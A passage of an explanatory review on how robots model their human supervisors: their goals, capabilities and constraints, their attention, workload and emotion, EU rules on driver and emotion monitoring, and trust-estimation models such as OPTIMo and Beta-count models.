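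For the main study, Angelopoulos and colleagues recruited 164 people online, of whom 110 remained after exclusions and dropouts. Participants saw where the toys were, and then fog covered the scene and the toys changed places. The robot asked whether it should start on the left or the right. Each participant met one of four versions:

- The full version went to the chosen place, reported the swap and asked what to do next.
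- The beliefs-only version reported the swap and carried on without asking.
- The desires-only version went to the chosen place and said that it was picking up the object the participant had suggested. It did not mention the swap.
- The version with neither went to the other place and said only that it was picking up the object.

Participants rated how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score. Both versions that reported the swap scored higher than both versions that didn't, and the full and beliefs-only versions did not differ significantly. The versions that reported the swap may have scored higher simply because they told people what had happened. A robot with no model of its user could do that by checking whether the toy in front of it was the one it expected.

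It is uncertain whether participants had fewer false beliefs, because the questionnaire had no question about where they now thought the toys were. Those who heard about the swap did rate the robot higher for helping them understand the changes. The trust results were weaker still. The researchers had predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most, but the beliefs-only version received the highest trust ratings. Its ratings differed significantly only from those of the version with neither (p = 0.014 for trust in the robot's performance and p = 0.006 for moral trust). With a correction for the six possible pairs of versions, only the difference in moral trust would remain significant.

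### What the supervisor can do

People also fail at things they understand. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) notes that Bayesian models of other minds had accounted for mistaken beliefs but rarely for mistaken goals, plans or actions. A robot that ignores such failures can mistake the result of a failed action for the person's goal.

Suppose a supervisor is landing a drone by hand, and its software starts with equal probabilities that she wants to land on a roof or in the courtyard below. She lands in the courtyard three times in a row. If the software assumes that she hits her target 95 per cent of the time, it will put the probability that she wanted the courtyard above 0.999. If it instead accounts for her landing in the courtyard 60 per cent of the time when she aims for the roof, the probability is only 0.80. The first estimate could also mislead a trust monitor.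 If the drone offers to land on the roof and she accepts, the monitor may treat this as her giving up her own goal to follow the drone's suggestion, when she has only accepted help with something she finds difficult.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, designed a planner that learns what each side can do. They call it the Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP, or TICC-POMDP. It defines capability as the probability that an action succeeds when someone attempts it, and separates this from the physics of what happens next:

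P(next state | action) = the sum, over success and failure, of P(next state | outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The planner estimates the probability of success by counting:

P(success) = successes / (successes + failures)

The counts start with imagined successes and failures. If the drone's software starts with eight successes and two failures, it estimates that the supervisor will succeed 80 per cent of the time. If she then succeeds four times and fails six times, the estimate falls to 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The planner keeps these counts in its hidden state along with the supervisor's goal, so it can revise both. The goal can change from one task to the next, while the counts carry over.

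Another set of counts represents what the person thinks the robot can do. The planner updates these counts each time the robot succeeds or fails, assuming that the person sees every outcome and reasons by Bayes' rule. This is an open-loop second-order model in Brooks and Szafir's sense, and it fails in the same way if the person is not watching.

The planner also earns a reward for making the person's beliefs about the robot accurate, so it will sometimes demonstrate what the robot can't do. The reward depends on the overlap between the success rate the person expects and the real one. If the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the overlap is 0.7 whether the person expects 90 per cent or 30 per cent. The overlap therefore measures how far off the person is, but not whether they expect too much or too little.

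### The shopping experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the planner with 28 people, each of whom worked with a real Fetch robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person knew. The person could not pick up bottles of corrosive cleaner, and the robot could not pick up sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks that showed only under ultraviolet light, so people picked a good one half the time, while the robot did so 80 per cent of the time. Each side had six turns, and the lists had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone.

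A robot that doesn't know about the cleaner can easily get the list wrong. If someone who needs a bottle picks up other things, the robot may infer that the list has no bottles and never fetch one. Half of the participants worked with a robot like this, which inferred the list but had no model of capability and no reward for correcting the person's expectations. The other half worked with the TICC-POMDP robot. Everyone played five rounds, each with a different list.

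Over the last three rounds combined, the teams with the TICC-POMDP robot collected items that matched their lists significantly better (p = 0.002), although only the fourth round showed a significant difference on its own. In simulations, the planner also inferred the list better as it learned what the simulated person could do. This supports the explanation that goals and capabilities have to be inferred together.

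The evidence on trust is weaker. After the final round, participants with the TICC-POMDP robot agreed more strongly that they trusted it to collaborate with them (p = 0.037). Ratings of whether the robot trusted participants, understood what they could do or could infer their intentions did not differ significantly between the two robots. The robots also differed in more than one way, so the higher trust could have come from the capability model, the robot's demonstrations of its limits or better results. The researchers also excluded four participants for saying the robot was worse than they were at picking up the bottle, which participants could not pick up at all. This is an awkward reason to exclude them, because the study was partly measuring people's beliefs about the robot's abilities.

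The planner can count a failure only if it can identify what the person was trying to do. In the experiment, participants could signal that they wanted an item but were unable to pick it up. A supervisor who misses the roof gives no such signal, so if the software has already inferred that she wanted the courtyard, it will count each miss as a success.

### Limits and prohibitions

A supervisor model has to include limits on the person, such as time, reach, skill and what they can see, and limits the person imposes, such as areas the robot must not enter and risks it must not take. Both kinds of limit can produce the same behaviour. A supervisor who never flies a drone beyond a ridge may lose the radio signal there, or she may have forbidden flights over the land on the other side. A drone that flew there by itself would help her in the first case and break her rule in the second.

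Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to infer constraints from what people avoid. They start with a model of the task without the constraint, including a known reward function, which predicts the routes people would normally take. Adding a constraint rules out some routes and makes the remaining ones more probable:

P(route | constraints) = exp(reward of the route) / the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted routes

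The best constraint rules out the most routes that people were expected to take, without ruling out any that they did take. Suppose the software expects the supervisor to route the drone over a school on three flights out of four, and she avoids the school on four flights in a row. The probability of this is about 0.004 without a constraint and 1 with a ban on flying over the school. If she also avoids a remote field that the software expected her to fly over on only 2 per cent of flights, a ban on the field raises the probability of her avoiding it only from about 0.92 to 1.

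If any constraint is allowed, the best fit to the demonstrations is always to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. In one test, 16 volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle. The researchers had learned the reward function from people who crossed the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed parts of it, and it marked three empty places as forbidden. A lower threshold for adding constraints would have found more of the obstacle but risked adding more false constraints.

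The obstacle was a physical limit on the volunteers. Scobee and Sastry treat what people can't do and what they mustn't do as the same kind of constraint, and give a car's top acceleration and a road's speed limit as examples. Their method also requires that nobody ever breaks a constraint, so a single emergency flight over the school would remove the ban on flying there from the drone's list.

### Why avoidance does not prove a prohibition

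The method needs to know the reward function because a strong dislike can produce the same avoidance as a ban. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that algorithms of this kind generally assume the rewards are known. This removes the ambiguity only if the assumed rewards are correct.

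Suppose the supervisor can avoid flying over a village by taking a three-minute detour. If she would give up eight minutes to avoid the houses, then with *β* = 1 the probability that she takes the detour on all of four flights is 0.97. If she has forbidden the drone to fly over the village, the probability is 1. Four flights are therefore almost no help in distinguishing a dislike from a ban, and forty would not settle it either. The drone can distinguish them only when the detour is longer. If it takes 15 minutes, a supervisor who merely dislikes flying over the houses will almost certainly do so, while one who has banned it will take the detour or cancel the flight. A drone that has never seen her face that choice has to guess or ask.

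Interventions give more direct evidence, because they show where the supervisor stops the robot. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) uses them to learn how close to an obstacle a supervisor will let a robot go. It assumes that the supervisor imagines how the robot will move and steps in when she thinks it may not be able to turn away in time. Someone who thinks the robot turns slowly will therefore step in earlier.

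Their program contains a set of beliefs the supervisor might hold about how sharply the robot can turn. For each one, it calculates how much clearance the robot could still keep from the obstacle at each point where she intervened. It then chooses the belief that makes these clearances most nearly equal, since she presumably steps in at about the same perceived risk each time. The robot can then turn away before she would step in. In a user study, this led to significantly fewer needless interventions than a standard safety controller (p = 0.033).

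This method comes closer to a model of trust than the other work on constraints, because it separates what the robot can do from what the supervisor thinks it can do. But it assumes that she never overestimates the robot's agility, so it can represent a supervisor who undertrusts the robot's steering but not one who overtrusts it.

### When the robot estimates its trust in the human

Some systems combine estimates of this kind into a single score for the person. *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (Petousakis, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for operators who remotely drove a robot around a simulated disaster site. The score measures artificial trust, meaning the robot's trust in the operator, not the operator's trust in the robot.

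The model takes the angle of the operator's head as a sign of attention, an estimate of where the operator is trying to go, and a measure of how far the robot's path departs from an ideal one. It converts each into a confidence between 0 and 1. For the head angle, the conversion is:

attention confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(2.5 × (angle − 17)))

Confidence is 0.92 at 16 degrees and 0.08 at 18 degrees, so in practice this is a switch. An earlier experiment had found that operators couldn't comfortably watch the screen with their heads turned more than 17 degrees. The model then takes a weighted average:

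| Input | Weight when facing the screen | Weight when turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Path error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Navigational intent | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Finally, it subtracts 0.2 for a collision and adds 0.033 for each successful inspection, so it takes about six inspections to offset one collision. For example, an operator facing the screen, with confidences of 0.93 for intent and 0.90 for path error, has a score of about 0.95. If the operator turns away and nothing else changes, the score drops to 0.46, and a collision would lower it to 0.26.

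Petousakis and colleagues tested the model by replaying recordings from an earlier experiment and ranking the operators by their average scores. They compared this ranking with one based on completion time, collisions and goals inspected, and with their own judgement of how well each operator drove. The rankings mostly agreed. The operators with the lowest scores had crashed and missed goals, although one who had crashed ranked in the middle, and one who had completed every goal without a crash ranked low.

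This is weak evidence, because the scores already included collisions and completed goals. The researchers also chose the weights by hand to spread the scores evenly. They call the work a pilot and say validation is the main thing to improve. The robot also didn't act on its estimate, so the test couldn't show whether the score would help it decide when to take over.

ATTUNE's score could even move in the opposite direction to the human's trust. A supervisor who trusts a drone may turn away from its display to do something else. ATTUNE would then rely on her less because she had turned her head, while a trust monitor might count the same movement as a sign that she was relying on the drone more.

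## Estimating attention, workload and emotion

A supervisor may let a drone fly into trouble because she trusts it, is looking at another display, or has no time to react. Her joystick movements look the same in all three cases. Sensors pointed at her or worn on her body can help tell these cases apart. Engineers use the sensors to estimate what she is attending to, how much of her capacity the work takes up, and what she feels.

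### From sensor to label

In most systems of this kind, a sensor records a signal, and software removes the parts that are clearly wrong. The software then condenses the rest into a few numbers, called features. A classifier turns the features into a probability for each state, and a threshold turns the probability into a label that the robot can act on.

Take an invented example in which a camera measures the supervisor's pupils, which widen with mental effort. The software discards the blinks and averages the pupil width over the last 30 seconds. Resting pupil size differs between people, so the software compares the average with her own usual value:

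*z* = (current value − her usual value) / her usual variation

If her pupils are usually 3.5 mm wide, vary by 0.35 mm and now measure 4.2 mm, *z* is 2. Her heart rate is also up, with a *z* of 1. A simple classifier might combine the two like this:

P(overloaded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z* for pupils + 0.8 × *z* for heart rate − 2)))

The result is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.6, the label is "overloaded", and the drone might hold back a message that can wait.

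But pupils also widen in dim light. If she has only looked from a bright map to a dark night-camera image, the pupil reading is the same and the drone still holds back the message. Once the software corrects for screen brightness, *z* for her pupils drops to 0 and the probability to 0.23. The software has to make this correction before classification, because the classifier receives only the number, not the reason it rose.

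An algorithm usually learns the weights from recordings labelled with a ground truth. A fair test uses people who were not in those recordings, because a robot's next supervisor will often be new to it. Successive half-minutes of one person's recording resemble each other, so a program trained on some of them can do well on the rest without having learned anything about people in general.

### Where the supervisor is looking

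Gaze is where the eyes point, and head pose is where the head points. Software can estimate head pose from an ordinary camera by finding points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and fitting a three-dimensional head model to them. Estimating gaze also requires a clear view of the pupils. The difference in precision matters when displays are close together. At 60 cm from a screen, an error of 2 degrees moves the estimated point by about 2 cm, while an error of 10 degrees moves it by about 11 cm, which could put it on the wrong drone's video.

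*Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025) studied people who remotely operated a robot in simulation, through a view that emphasised one region of the scene. In most cases their heads pointed towards that region, except when something outside it caught their attention. This is fair evidence that head direction follows attention, but the study compared head direction with the region the interface emphasised, so it can't show that people noticed what was there.

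In *Attune*, Zhou and Hong (2026) asked people directly what drew their gaze. Their tool, which is unrelated to the ATTUNE score for artificial trust, is for people who supervise several robots at once. It picks out the moments when a supervisor's gaze shifts in a meaningful way, helps her annotate what drew her eye, and gives her a summary of her gaze patterns to review. The ground truth is her own explanation, which could be wrong because people don't always know why they looked somewhere. Gaze patterns varied in the study, so a fixed rule such as "ten seconds without a glance means neglect" would probably misjudge some supervisors. Zhou and Hong built the tool to help designers before a robot goes into service. They describe gaze patterns but don't report an accuracy figure for new people.

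### The camera in the car

Many cars already estimate their drivers' attention. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the European Union has needed an advanced driver distraction warning system, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The rule applies to all drivers, including those who supervise partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

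A typical system has a camera behind the steering wheel, according to the French government's information site Service Public. The software estimates where the driver is looking and times how long they look away from the road. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) define the zone that counts as distraction. It lies below a plane that slopes down at 30 degrees from the driver's eyes, so it includes the lap, the gear shifter and usually a phone held low. It excludes the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. It also excludes anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right, unless the manufacturer chooses to include part of that area.

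At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver once they have looked into this zone for 3.5 seconds, during which the car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. From 20 km/h up to 50 km/h the limit is 6 seconds, so a car just below 50 km/h can travel about 83 metres before the warning. Conditions that make the driver's gaze harder to read can add 1.5 seconds. The warning combines a light or message with a sound, a vibration or both, and it may intensify until the driver looks up.

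A timer of this kind can miss intermittent and mental distraction. A driver who repeatedly looks down for 3 seconds and up for 1 could spend three-quarters of the journey looking at a phone without a warning, if the manufacturer's software counts the second on the road as a real glance. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else will never set off the timer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) covers only long visual distraction because the technology was immature, but the Commission plans requirements for intermittent and mental distraction by July 2027.

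The approval test is also lenient. It requires only one driver, who by default has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask. Manufacturers are supposed to supply separate evidence that the system works for a wider range of drivers. If the system misses a distraction, testers can repeat the test with the driver behaving differently, because the European Commission accepts that any interpretation of human behaviour is uncertain.

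The rule lets manufacturers design the distraction warning to switch itself off while partial automation is driving, as long as the automation has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The 3.5-second and 6-second limits therefore need not apply to the drivers who most resemble a robot's supervisor. The definitions in the annexes don't cover what makes a monitoring system appropriate.

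Approval also does not show that monitoring keeps drivers engaged. The test checks that a warning comes on when somebody looks at their knee or the gear shifter. A test of engagement would have to compare drivers with and without monitoring, and measure how well each group took over when the automation failed. The Commission estimates that distraction causes between 10 and 30 per cent of crashes in Europe, which is a good reason to try warnings but does not measure how many crashes they prevent. Depending on the manufacturer, drivers can also switch off the warning or the whole system until they next start the car.

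Such a system estimates attention, not trust. A driver who watches the road may distrust the automation or simply want to avoid the alarm.

### How hard the supervisor is working

Workload is the ratio of the demands of a person's tasks to the resources the person has to meet them. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025) divides it into seven components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech, gross motor, fine motor and tactile. An overloaded supervisor can't keep up, but a robot that removes as much work as possible can also do harm, because an underloaded supervisor may stop paying attention to the task.

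Pupil size and heart rate are the easiest signals to collect, but both also respond to things other than mental work. Pupils react to light, for example, and walking raises heart rate. Measuring the brain is more direct. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and follows changes within a fraction of a second. But movement disturbs these small signals, so the usual advice is to record people who are sitting calmly. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and skull into the outer part of the brain. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the light that returns shows where blood oxygen is changing. fNIRS is slower than EEG because the blood responds several seconds after the brain cells do.

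A secondary task can be used to estimate workload without a body sensor. The supervisor gets a small extra job, such as pressing a button when a lamp comes on, and the software measures how much worse she does it as the main job gets harder. If she responds in 0.6 seconds during a quiet spell and 1.5 seconds while steering a drone through trees, she probably has less spare capacity while steering. However, the extra job adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and she may sensibly ignore the lamp when she needs to focus on the drone.

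### Forecasting overload

An estimate of current workload often comes too late to help, because by the time the software detects an overload, the supervisor may already be making mistakes. Giolando and Adams therefore tried to predict workload one to four minutes ahead. Their 64 participants supervised a simulated aircraft, walking between two stations to keep a drifting target centred, reset lights and gauges, balance fuel tanks and answer radio calls. The lights and gauges needed attention once in an entire quiet period, 5 times a minute in a normal period and 15 times a minute in an overloaded one.

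Participants wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone, motion trackers and armbands. Existing software turned these signals into an estimate of each workload component. It estimated cognitive workload from heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, pupil diameter, blinks and background noise. A neural network then predicted future workload from the recent history of these estimates. The researchers tested the network on participants whose data it had not been trained on, and compared its predictions with workload values from IMPRINT Pro, a program that calculates how demanding a set of tasks should be.

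This table gives the average correlations for cognitive workload when the network used all seven components. The researchers consider 0.5 acceptable and anything above 0.7 high.

| History used | 1 minute ahead | 2 minutes ahead | 4 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 30 seconds | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 1 minute | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 minutes | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
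| 4 minutes | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The one-minute forecasts are good for people who were not in the network's training data, and much better than assuming that nothing changes. Giolando and Adams report that two minutes of history are enough when all seven components are available. In the table, this is true for one- and two-minute forecasts, but the four-minute forecast becomes acceptable only with four minutes of history.

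That sudden improvement may come from the experiment's fixed schedule. Each period lasted exactly 7.5 minutes. If the workload hadn't changed in the last four minutes, it had to change within the next three and a half, so a forecast four minutes ahead always fell in a new period. A network with four minutes of history could learn this pattern. Real missions have no fixed schedule, so the four-minute result needs to be tested with periods of varying length.

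IMPRINT Pro is also an odd ground truth for a supervisor's strain, because it models the tasks rather than the person. An expert and a beginner who face the same schedule get the same value, although the beginner may be struggling. Giolando and Adams therefore call these values pseudo ground truth. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar aircraft task in which participants also rated their own workload. On the first day they rated six kinds aloud from 1 to 5, three times in each condition. Such ratings can distinguish the expert from the beginner, but people have to interrupt the task to give them, and speaking is itself one of the six kinds of workload.

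### What the supervisor feels

Emotion recognition most often starts with the face. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) describes a system in which one program finds the face in a video image and another assigns it to one of seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. Voice systems use features such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Skin conductance sensors pass a tiny current across the skin, usually on the fingers or palm. Skin conducts better as the sweat glands become active. Conductance rises when a person becomes aroused, meaning alert and worked up, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant.

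These methods are poorly suited to remote operators because a mask can hide the face, noise can drown out the voice, and hand movements disturb sensors on the skin. Qi, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm*, tried to infer the operator's emotion from the robot's movements instead. The operator wears a glove with four markers, which six cameras track so that a robot arm can copy the hand's movements.

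In a preliminary trial with one volunteer, the arm moved more erratically when he listened to audio chosen to make him joyful or annoyed than when he was neutral. This suggests that movement shows arousal more clearly than whether a feeling is pleasant. He performed all the repetitions for one emotion before starting the next, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference.

In the main experiment, 10 participants made gestures in the air and traced lines while audio put them into one of five states: joy, pleasure, sadness, annoyance or neutral. The researchers used two methods to classify the movements. Dynamic time warping compares two movements after stretching or shortening them to line up, and a convolutional neural network learns its own patterns from the data. Some models were trained on data from the person being tested, and others only on data from other people.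 Accuracy averaged 83.3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five equally common states. That average alone doesn't show how well the system would work with a new operator.

This is a strong result for such indirect evidence, but the experiment had only 10 participants. The ground truth was the state that the audio was supposed to produce, so a participant amused by the annoying sounds would still count as annoyed. We also learn little from the experiment about emotions that arise from the work. A supervisor who is annoyed because the robot keeps dropping things will change what she asks it to do as well as how she moves her hand, and the system would have to separate these two changes.

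### Whether expressions reveal feelings

Psychologists have a more basic objection to emotion recognition, especially from faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements do not map reliably onto feelings. Angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or looking into the sun. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite the review and quote a passage of the EU's AI Act that criticises such systems for "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability".

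Suppose, for example, that a supervisor is angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowls during 30 per cent of her angry moments and 10 per cent of her other moments. When the camera detects a scowl, the probability that she is angry is only 14 per cent, even if the software recognises scowls perfectly.

One reply is that a robot can consider the situation as well as the face. If the drone has just crashed, the probability that the supervisor is angry might be 0.40 before the robot sees her face, and a scowl then raises it to 0.67. Another reply is that a robot can learn what is normal for her. If she scowls during 25 per cent of her calm moments because she concentrates hard, a scowl after the crash raises the probability only to 0.44.

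The replies are right, but much of the objection still holds. In the crash example, most of the evidence comes from the crash itself, and the personal baseline helps mainly by letting the robot disregard the supervisor's scowl.

*MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025) presents a dataset from industrial work with robots that combines brain, heart, skin, breathing and muscle signals with faces and voices. The first models built on it extracted useful information about stress and cognitive load from the body's signals, but high accuracy remained difficult. Even with all these sensors, a robot's estimate of a supervisor's stress would be uncertain.

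### What employers in the EU may infer

A robot's supervisor is usually at work, and the EU restricts emotion recognition there. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has barred companies from selling, deploying or using AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the wording of this point is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the new text. Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which brings duties that apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

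The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the ban, although they don't bind the courts. They define the workplace broadly enough to include cars and temporary outdoor sites. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, which for this purpose include faces, voices, heartbeats, EEG and the way a person types or moves, but not written text. An employer who used Qi and colleagues' method could well fall under the ban, because the robot's movements reflect how the operator moves. Qi and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid the privacy problems of filming operators.

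The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, rather than an emotion, so an employer may use a system that detects tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission holds, however, that general monitoring of stress at work is not a permitted safety measure, and that an employer may not measure workers' anxiety or boredom unless stress or lack of concentration would pose a specific danger, for example in work with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess performance.

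The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and a system to detect burnout or depression among staff does not qualify. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not to property. The employer must also ask whether something less intrusive would work. Monitoring a supervisor who is steering a heavy drone above a crowd might fall within the safety exception, while monitoring one who is counting stock in an empty warehouse probably would not.

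One signal can support several labels, which creates a difficulty for a robot's designer. A raised heart rate might be used to estimate fatigue, workload or stress, and the choice of label could decide whether the system is legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that emotions are hard to distinguish from physical states that look like them. Attention raises a similar problem, because the Commission allows an examiner to track where students look during an online test, but not to use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention.

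Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, which make up much of a supervisor model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban mentions only emotions and seems to exclude intentions, but the Commission reads it as covering both. On the Commission's reading, a robot that infers from an employee's gaze which object she means to pick up could need a safety justification.

The law is even less clear on whether an employer may infer a supervisor's trust from her face, pulse or gaze. The Commission warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and Lee and See define trust as an attitude. But the Commission's own example is an angry attitude, which is plainly emotional, so the warning may not apply to trust.

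## Estimating trust from the robot's record and the supervisor's interventions

A drone can estimate how much its supervisor trusts it from its performance log, the times she took over the controls, and the ratings it occasionally asks her for. It doesn't need a camera on her face or a sensor strapped to her chest. Trust is a hidden variable, but the drone's performance raises or lowers it, and it is reflected in the supervisor's interventions and ratings.

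In most early studies, people rated their trust once, at the end of the experiment. Guo and Yang call this a snapshot and point out that two people can give the same rating while one is losing trust and the other is gaining it. Asking more often would reveal the difference but interrupt the work, so a model has to estimate trust between ratings. Guo and Yang say such a model should reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its level a moment earlier, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as the person gets to know the machine.

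Lee and Moray published an early model of this kind, known as ARMAV, in 1992. It calculates trust from the previous level of trust, task performance and any failures of the automation. Later researchers often test their own models against it.

### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), from 2015, also uses the supervisor's interventions. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), Xu tested it with data from 21 people who supervised a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a boundary on the ground, such as a highway, a narrow forest path or a coastline, and the supervisor could take over with a gamepad. Participants earned points at a tenth of the normal rate while steering, which discouraged them from flying the whole route by hand. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the gamepad prompted them to press a button to report whether their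 trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They also rated their trust after each of the ten sessions.

The share of a session that participants spent intervening was strongly related to their trust ratings (p well below 0.01). The robot's own record of failures was only weakly related to them (p = 0.08). This may be because the program recorded a failure only when it couldn't produce a steering command. If a drone follows the wrong road but keeps producing steering commands, the program records no failure, but the supervisor will still take over.

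Ratings also varied a great deal between people, so Xu fitted a separate version of OPTIMo to each person. The participants all supervised the same program on the same routes, so the robot could hardly account for the differences between them. The variation therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with a review by Hancock and colleagues, summarised in *When To Seek Help* (2024), which found that the robot's qualities influence trust most and the person's characteristics least.

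OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a map of how several quantities influence one another, repeated for each step in time. In each step, of 3 seconds for example, the program first allows for the robot's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × change in performance

Performance is 1 when the drone's program works and 0 when it fails. For one participant, *a* was −0.0089, *b* was 0.0153 and *c* was 0.0029. On a scale from 0 to 1, this person's expected trust rises by 0.0064 with each step of good work. It falls by 0.0118 in the first step of a failure and by 0.0089 in each further step. A minute of failure would lower trust by 0.18, and the drone would need to work well for about 84 seconds to restore it.

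The program then considers whether the supervisor intervened. For the same participant, the calculation is:

P(intervention) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

*x* = 131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust + 83.8 × outside reason

The outside reason is 1 if the supervisor is switching the drone to a new boundary and 0 otherwise. If trust stays at 0.80, the probability of an intervention is 0.996, but at 0.85 it is 0.09. Such a sharp drop probably reflects the small amount of data from one person more than it reflects trust.

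OPTIMo includes a term for outside reasons to intervene, so it doesn't treat an intervention prompted by a change of target as a sign of distrust, as long as its input includes that change. It has no separate term for a supervisor who takes over because she is confident that she can fly better herself, only a constant for how readily each person intervenes.

The program divides the trust scale into 300 intervals and keeps a probability for each. The performance formula shifts these probabilities up or down the scale, and Bayes' rule then updates them according to whether the supervisor intervened. Bayes' rule also updates them from button presses and ratings, allowing for accidental presses, which several participants recalled making. Every level of trust starts out equally probable, because participants said they found it hard to rate a robot they hadn't worked with.

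### How well OPTIMo predicted the ratings

Xu fitted each person's model to the first five sessions and then predicted that person's ratings in the last five. The root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives large errors extra weight, averaged 0.16 with 3-second steps and 0.12 with one step per session. A personal version of ARMAV that used only the robot's record of failures had an error of 0.32. A single ARMAV for all participants had an error of 0.14, but it used an extra measure of performance that a working robot wouldn't normally have.

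OPTIMo's lead over the personal ARMAV is large, but the last five sessions repeated the routes of the first five, so the test shows how well OPTIMo predicts a familiar person's trust on familiar routes. During the test, OPTIMo also had the supervisor's button presses, which reported every few seconds whether her trust had changed and so gave it much of the information it was trying to infer.

The results give little evidence that OPTIMo follows changes in trust better than a simple tally of each person's button presses. The tally, which counted +1 for a gain in trust and −1 for a loss, correlated significantly with the ratings for 38 per cent of participants, while OPTIMo's predictions did so for 33 per cent. Neither method had much chance of reaching significance, even at the lenient threshold of 0.10, because each person gave only five ratings in the test sessions. A robot could at least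 try to compare OPTIMo's estimates directly with its own reliability, which it couldn't do with the tally because the totals have no fixed scale.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang use a simpler rule. They describe trust with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Here *α* works as a running count of good experiences and *β* as a running count of bad ones:

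expected trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

after a success, add *w*ₛ to *α*; after a failure, add *w*_f to *β*

The weights *w*ₛ and *w*_f set how much each success and failure matters to a particular person. Suppose a new supervisor starts at Beta(6,4), and for her a success counts as 1 and a failure as 3:

| What happens | *α* | *β* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
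| One failure | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
| Nine more successes | 20 | 7 | 0.74 |
| Another failure | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |

One failure almost cancels five successes, and the drone needs nine more successes to pass the earlier level of trust. The second failure lowers trust by less than the first, 0.07 compared with 0.12, because the supervisor has more experience with the drone by then. Trust in the Beta model therefore stabilizes as the supervisor gains experience. In ARMAV and OPTIMo, a given change in performance changes trust by a fixed amount, however long the person has worked with the robot.

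If the robot's reliability *r* stays the same, expected trust settles at:

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

This supervisor's trust in a detector that is right 80 per cent of the time settles at 0.57. A monitor that subtracts reliability from trust would calculate a gap of −0.23 and report undertrust for as long as she works with the detector. The size of the gap doesn't show whether she is really undertrusting it. If a missed threat harms her far more than a correct detection helps her, 0.57 may be a sensible level of trust in a detector that misses some threats.

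### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Part of the asymmetry between gaining and losing trust comes from the limits of the scale, since trust of 0.8 has more room to fall than to rise. If successes and failures both count as 1, a success raises trust at Beta(8,2) from 0.80 to 0.82, and a failure lowers it to 0.73. Near the bottom of the scale the effect is reversed, even for someone who weighs failures heavily. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 3, a success raises trust at Beta(2,8) from 0.20 to 0.27, while a failure lowers it only to 0.15.

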